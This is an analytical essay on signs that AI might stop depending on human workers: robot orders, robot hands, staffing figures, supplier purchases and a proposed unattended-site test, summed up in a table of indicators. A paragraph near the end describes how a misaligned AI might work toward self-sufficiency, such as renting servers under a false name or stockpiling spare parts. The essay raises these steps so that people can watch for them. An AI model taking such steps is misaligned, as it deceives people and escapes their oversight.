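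A factory that has run 20 humanoid robots for a year knows things their maker won't publish, such as how often they fell over, how many technicians they needed and how much work they did. If it then orders 500 more, it has probably concluded that they are worth the money. So far, most car plants have only a handful, and in August 2026 people were still faster than the robots, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

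Repeat orders could mislead if the customer had another reason to place them. A car company may own shares in the robot maker, or a local government may pay half the bill. Stronger evidence would be orders for thousands of robots from companies in several unrelated industries, none of which had invested in the manufacturer.

Cotra would also like a graph of how much robot hands are improving and how fast companies are making humanoids. Progress in hands would be hard to plot because laboratories test them in different ways. Google DeepMind's humanoid screwed in a light bulb on 36% of its attempts in 2026. If that rose to 99% in 2028, in buildings the robot had never seen and with outsiders running the test, Lee's forecast would look much too slow. If it was still below 50%, Cotra's would look doubtful. She said she would push back her forecast for the robot path if general-purpose robotics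 was totally stagnant for the next couple of years.

Robots could spread without better hands, though. Lee himself said that if cheap, reliable robots had bad hands, people might redesign machines to suit them, such as by adding bigger knobs. A hand test might then show no progress while robots moved into one factory after another. This is one reason to rely more on repeat orders than on test scores.

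### Staff and ownership

Data centres already employ very few people for their cost. According to an analysis by Data Centre Geeks, cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*, AI data centres typically have 15 to 300 workers, and the most efficient large ones create one permanent job for every $33 million invested. Meta's $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana is expected to have 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones.

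Figures like these are often promises made before a site opens. Backers of a planned data centre in Queensland, Australia, say it would create 1,400 lasting jobs, but the Data Centre Geeks yardstick gives about 700. At Abilene, Oracle's representatives promised 1,000, but the Texas Tribune's figure was about 100. Comparing that promise with the later count would make the difference look like rapid automation.

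The permanent staff are also only a small part of the labour that goes into a data centre. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the workforce at the Abilene site at over 5,000, presumably nearly all of them builders. If construction takes two years and the site lasts for 20, the builders' work is equivalent to 500 full-time jobs over the life of the site, five times the number of permanent staff. An AI that had automated every technician's job in Abilene would have automated about a sixth of the human work on the site.

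Wafers shipped per employee at TSMC fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2024, so this measure doesn't yet show chipmaking becoming less dependent on people. The company grew from about 51,000 employees to about 84,000, while its annual shipments rose only from about 10 million wafers to about 13 million. The fall doesn't mean that TSMC became less automated, because the newest chips take many more steps to make and the company hired a lot of people for research and for plants that had not yet opened. But if chipmaking is going to need almost nobody by 2036, wafers per employee should start rising soon.

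Staffing can also fall because employers can't find people to hire. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, 2026) lists staff shortages among the industry's problems. If a data centre has ten vacancies and postpones its maintenance, it has fewer staff per megawatt but is no closer to running by itself.

Suppliers' ownership might change before their staffing does, if AI companies take over the slow ones, as Cotra suggests they could. AI companies and their investors have made some early moves in this direction. Google designs its own AI chips, though TSMC makes them, and in December 2025 its parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy the energy developer Intersect. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB.

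None of these deals reduces the number of people working in power stations. Alphabet wants electricity for its data centres, and would want it just as much if people were going to run every power plant for another century. A purchase would be a stronger sign that the dependence is ending if the new owner put its own AI in charge of the plant and staff numbers then fell faster than at similar plants nearby.

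### Humanoids or any automation

Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning sign, because he expects specialised machines to keep needing a person beside them. If robotics advances quickly and companies still make few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people have an essential role. If the number of humanoids grew rapidly, he said, it would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. If they take over a larger and larger share of jobs, he could see that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

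Cotra cares less about which kind of machine does the work. She would conclude that progress was slow if no form of automation was taking over more of the industrial stack. She thinks specialised robots might account for much of the fall in the number of people AI needs, but she expects full automation to rely heavily on general-purpose robots. She also allows that Lee may be right about the last stage of automation, which might require humanoids or something more exotic.

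Cotra's and Lee's measures track different events. Suppose specialised machines take over 99% of the work that 20 million people now do. AI still can't survive without the remaining 200,000 people, but they are much easier to watch, pay and replace than 20 million, so people have lost a lot of leverage. Cotra's measure would detect this change, but Lee's would not, because AI would still depend on people. Lee's measure is better for the final step to zero workers, since a specialised machine can't do the odd jobs that are left over.

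Lee's reasoning doesn't require the machine to have a human shape. One with wheels and two grippers would threaten the last 1% just as much if it could carry the parts, fix the other machines and unload the lorry. So it may be simplest to check whether anything has taken over the job of the person who now stands beside the specialised machine.

Robot prices, results on tests of robot hands, and repeat orders should change first, because companies won't fill power stations with robots until the robots pay for themselves in car plants. Robots that run for long periods without repair visits, and robots that repair each other, would come late. The early signs would give people more time to react, but they have been less reliable, as Lee found with delivery robots.

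If AI ended its dependence through the bacteria-like machines that Cotra imagines, counting robots would give no warning, because those machines would not need hands or repeat orders from car companies.

### Why the end may be hard to date

Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. A chip plant with 30 human employees might stop for good without them, or it might lose only an hour of production a week.

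In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses three terms that help explain the difficulty. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could just barely produce something without any people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing all the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when it would do better without people, as has happened in chess.

Employment figures could look reassuring long after the dependence had ended, because people would stay in their jobs until they were no longer worth their wages, which might be years after AI could have survived without them. Employers also have no reason to test for adequacy. If a plant would make 2% of its usual output without people, no manager would send everyone home to find out. Cotra thinks the same is true of AI research, and she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy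 there without anyone noticing.

Adequate plants would not quite be enough to make AI self-sufficient, because they would also have to replace machines faster than the machines wear out. Suppose an AI has a million chips that last six years on average. It loses about 167,000 in the first year. If unattended plants can make 50,000 a year, they are adequate, but the number of working chips will shrink to about 300,000. The AI could survive at that level for as long as the plants kept working, but it would not grow.

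Hidden operators could make the dependence seem to have ended before it has. A warehouse of 500 robots may look unattended while ten people in another country steer the ones that get stuck. The company has little reason to mention them, especially if it is about to sell shares. Publicity causes a similar problem, because a video of a robot doing a job once doesn't show that it can do the job reliably. iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek* reports that carmakers are considering "dark factories" that could cut the cost of a car by up to a third, but that humanoid companies are still pretending until they have a product.

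People could overestimate or underestimate how much a site still depends on human workers, and each mistake calls for different evidence. To find hidden operators, an inspector could ask for the records of every remote connection to the site. To find out whether the visible workers are still needed, someone would have to remove them and see whether the site keeps running.

An AI that wanted to be free of people might also leave traces. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would become self-sufficient, then watching for those steps. Even a model that tried to take over next summer, unable to run a chip plant, would first have to make itself less dependent on people. It might rent servers under a false name or order more spare parts than its data centre could use.

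### A test without people

An informative test would be to keep people out of one site, such as a data centre with its own power station, for six months. The AI would have to keep the site working and leave it in as good a state as it found it, using robots and only the spare parts that were in the building at the start. Nobody could steer the robots from outside, and inspectors would check every connection to make sure.

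Six months without a fault would prove little about whether robots can do the repairs, because Microsoft's sealed underwater data center ran for two years with none. The testers would need to cause faults without warning. They might burst a coolant pipe, jam a door, put a defective pump among the spares and disable the robot that was best at fixing pumps. Some faults should happen together, since a fire in a power unit can also cut off the lights and the network.

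The number of faults matters more than the number of months. If the robots repaired 30 out of 30, their true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, which would give them only a 4% chance of repairing all of the next 30. If they repaired 300 out of 300, their true failure rate would probably be below 1%, which would give them at least a 74% chance of repairing all of the next 30. Ten sites could produce 300 faults sooner than one site could.

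Even then, the spare parts would have come from factories staffed by people. Passing the test would show that AI could maintain a data centre, but similar tests at mines, chip plants and parts makers would be needed to show that AI could replace the data centre. Six months is also too short a test to cover replacing a worn-out transformer or refuelling a reactor.

The test carries some of the danger that AI Impacts saw in asking an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, because it is a smaller version of the same request. The AI would get practice, and the company that ran the test would end up with a product to sell and a site that needed no people. It would be safer to test robots that run on separate, less capable AI, but the result would be weaker evidence of what the best systems could do.

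Emergencies also provide some of this information. When the coronavirus reached New York in 2020, the state's grid operator had control-room staff live on site so that they wouldn't catch it. Evidently it wasn't willing to leave the grid to computers for a few weeks. If a storm or a strike keeps everyone away from a chip plant in 2030, it will be worth finding out how long the plant kept running and what stopped it.

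These signs have no agreed thresholds. The ones in this table are rough choices that would be hard to reach by accident.

| Sign | Early or late | Late 2026 | Change that would count | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People AI needs | Falls throughout | Tens of millions (Cotra's guess) | Under 100,000 for today's amount of AI | Leaving out builders, suppliers and farmers |
| Time with nobody on site | Late | Long at a few special sites; large data centres have staff | Six months at ordinary sites in every layer, with faults repaired | Remote operators; postponed maintenance |
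| Robots repairing robots | Late | Robots change their own batteries | Most repairs, including hands, without a technician | People mending the swapped parts elsewhere |
| Robots making robots | Late | UBTECH does not disclose the share | About an hour of human work per robot, parts included | Counting only final assembly |
| Humanoid price, life and repeat orders | Early | A handful in most car plants | Repeat orders for thousands, at about $5 per working hour | Subsidies; customers who own shares in the maker |
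| Hands | Early | 36% success at screwing in a bulb | 99% in unfamiliar buildings, tested by outsiders | Machines redesigned so that bad hands will do |
| Staff per unit of output | Early in data centres, late in mines | Low in data centres; rising at TSMC | Halving every two years in all layers | Contractors, vacancies and early promises |
| AI companies buying suppliers | Early | Deals in energy and robotics | Staff fall faster than at similar plants | Purchases made only to secure supply |
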